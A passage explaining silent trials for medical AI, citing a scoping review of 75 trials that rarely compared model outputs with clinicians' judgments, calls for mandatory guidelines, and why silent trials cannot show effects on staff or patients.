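Many silent trials also skip the most important comparison, between the model's outputs and what clinicians at the site established. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer reported making this comparison. No formal guidelines existed for running such trials. Melissa McCradden, who worked on the kidney study and leads a project to write them, wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for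 safer AI use in medicine*.

A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the predictions or whether patients will benefit. Answering those questions requires a trial in which staff see the predictions. Accuracy is then harder to measure, because a doctor may act on a correct warning and prevent the predicted event, which makes the warning look like a false alarm.
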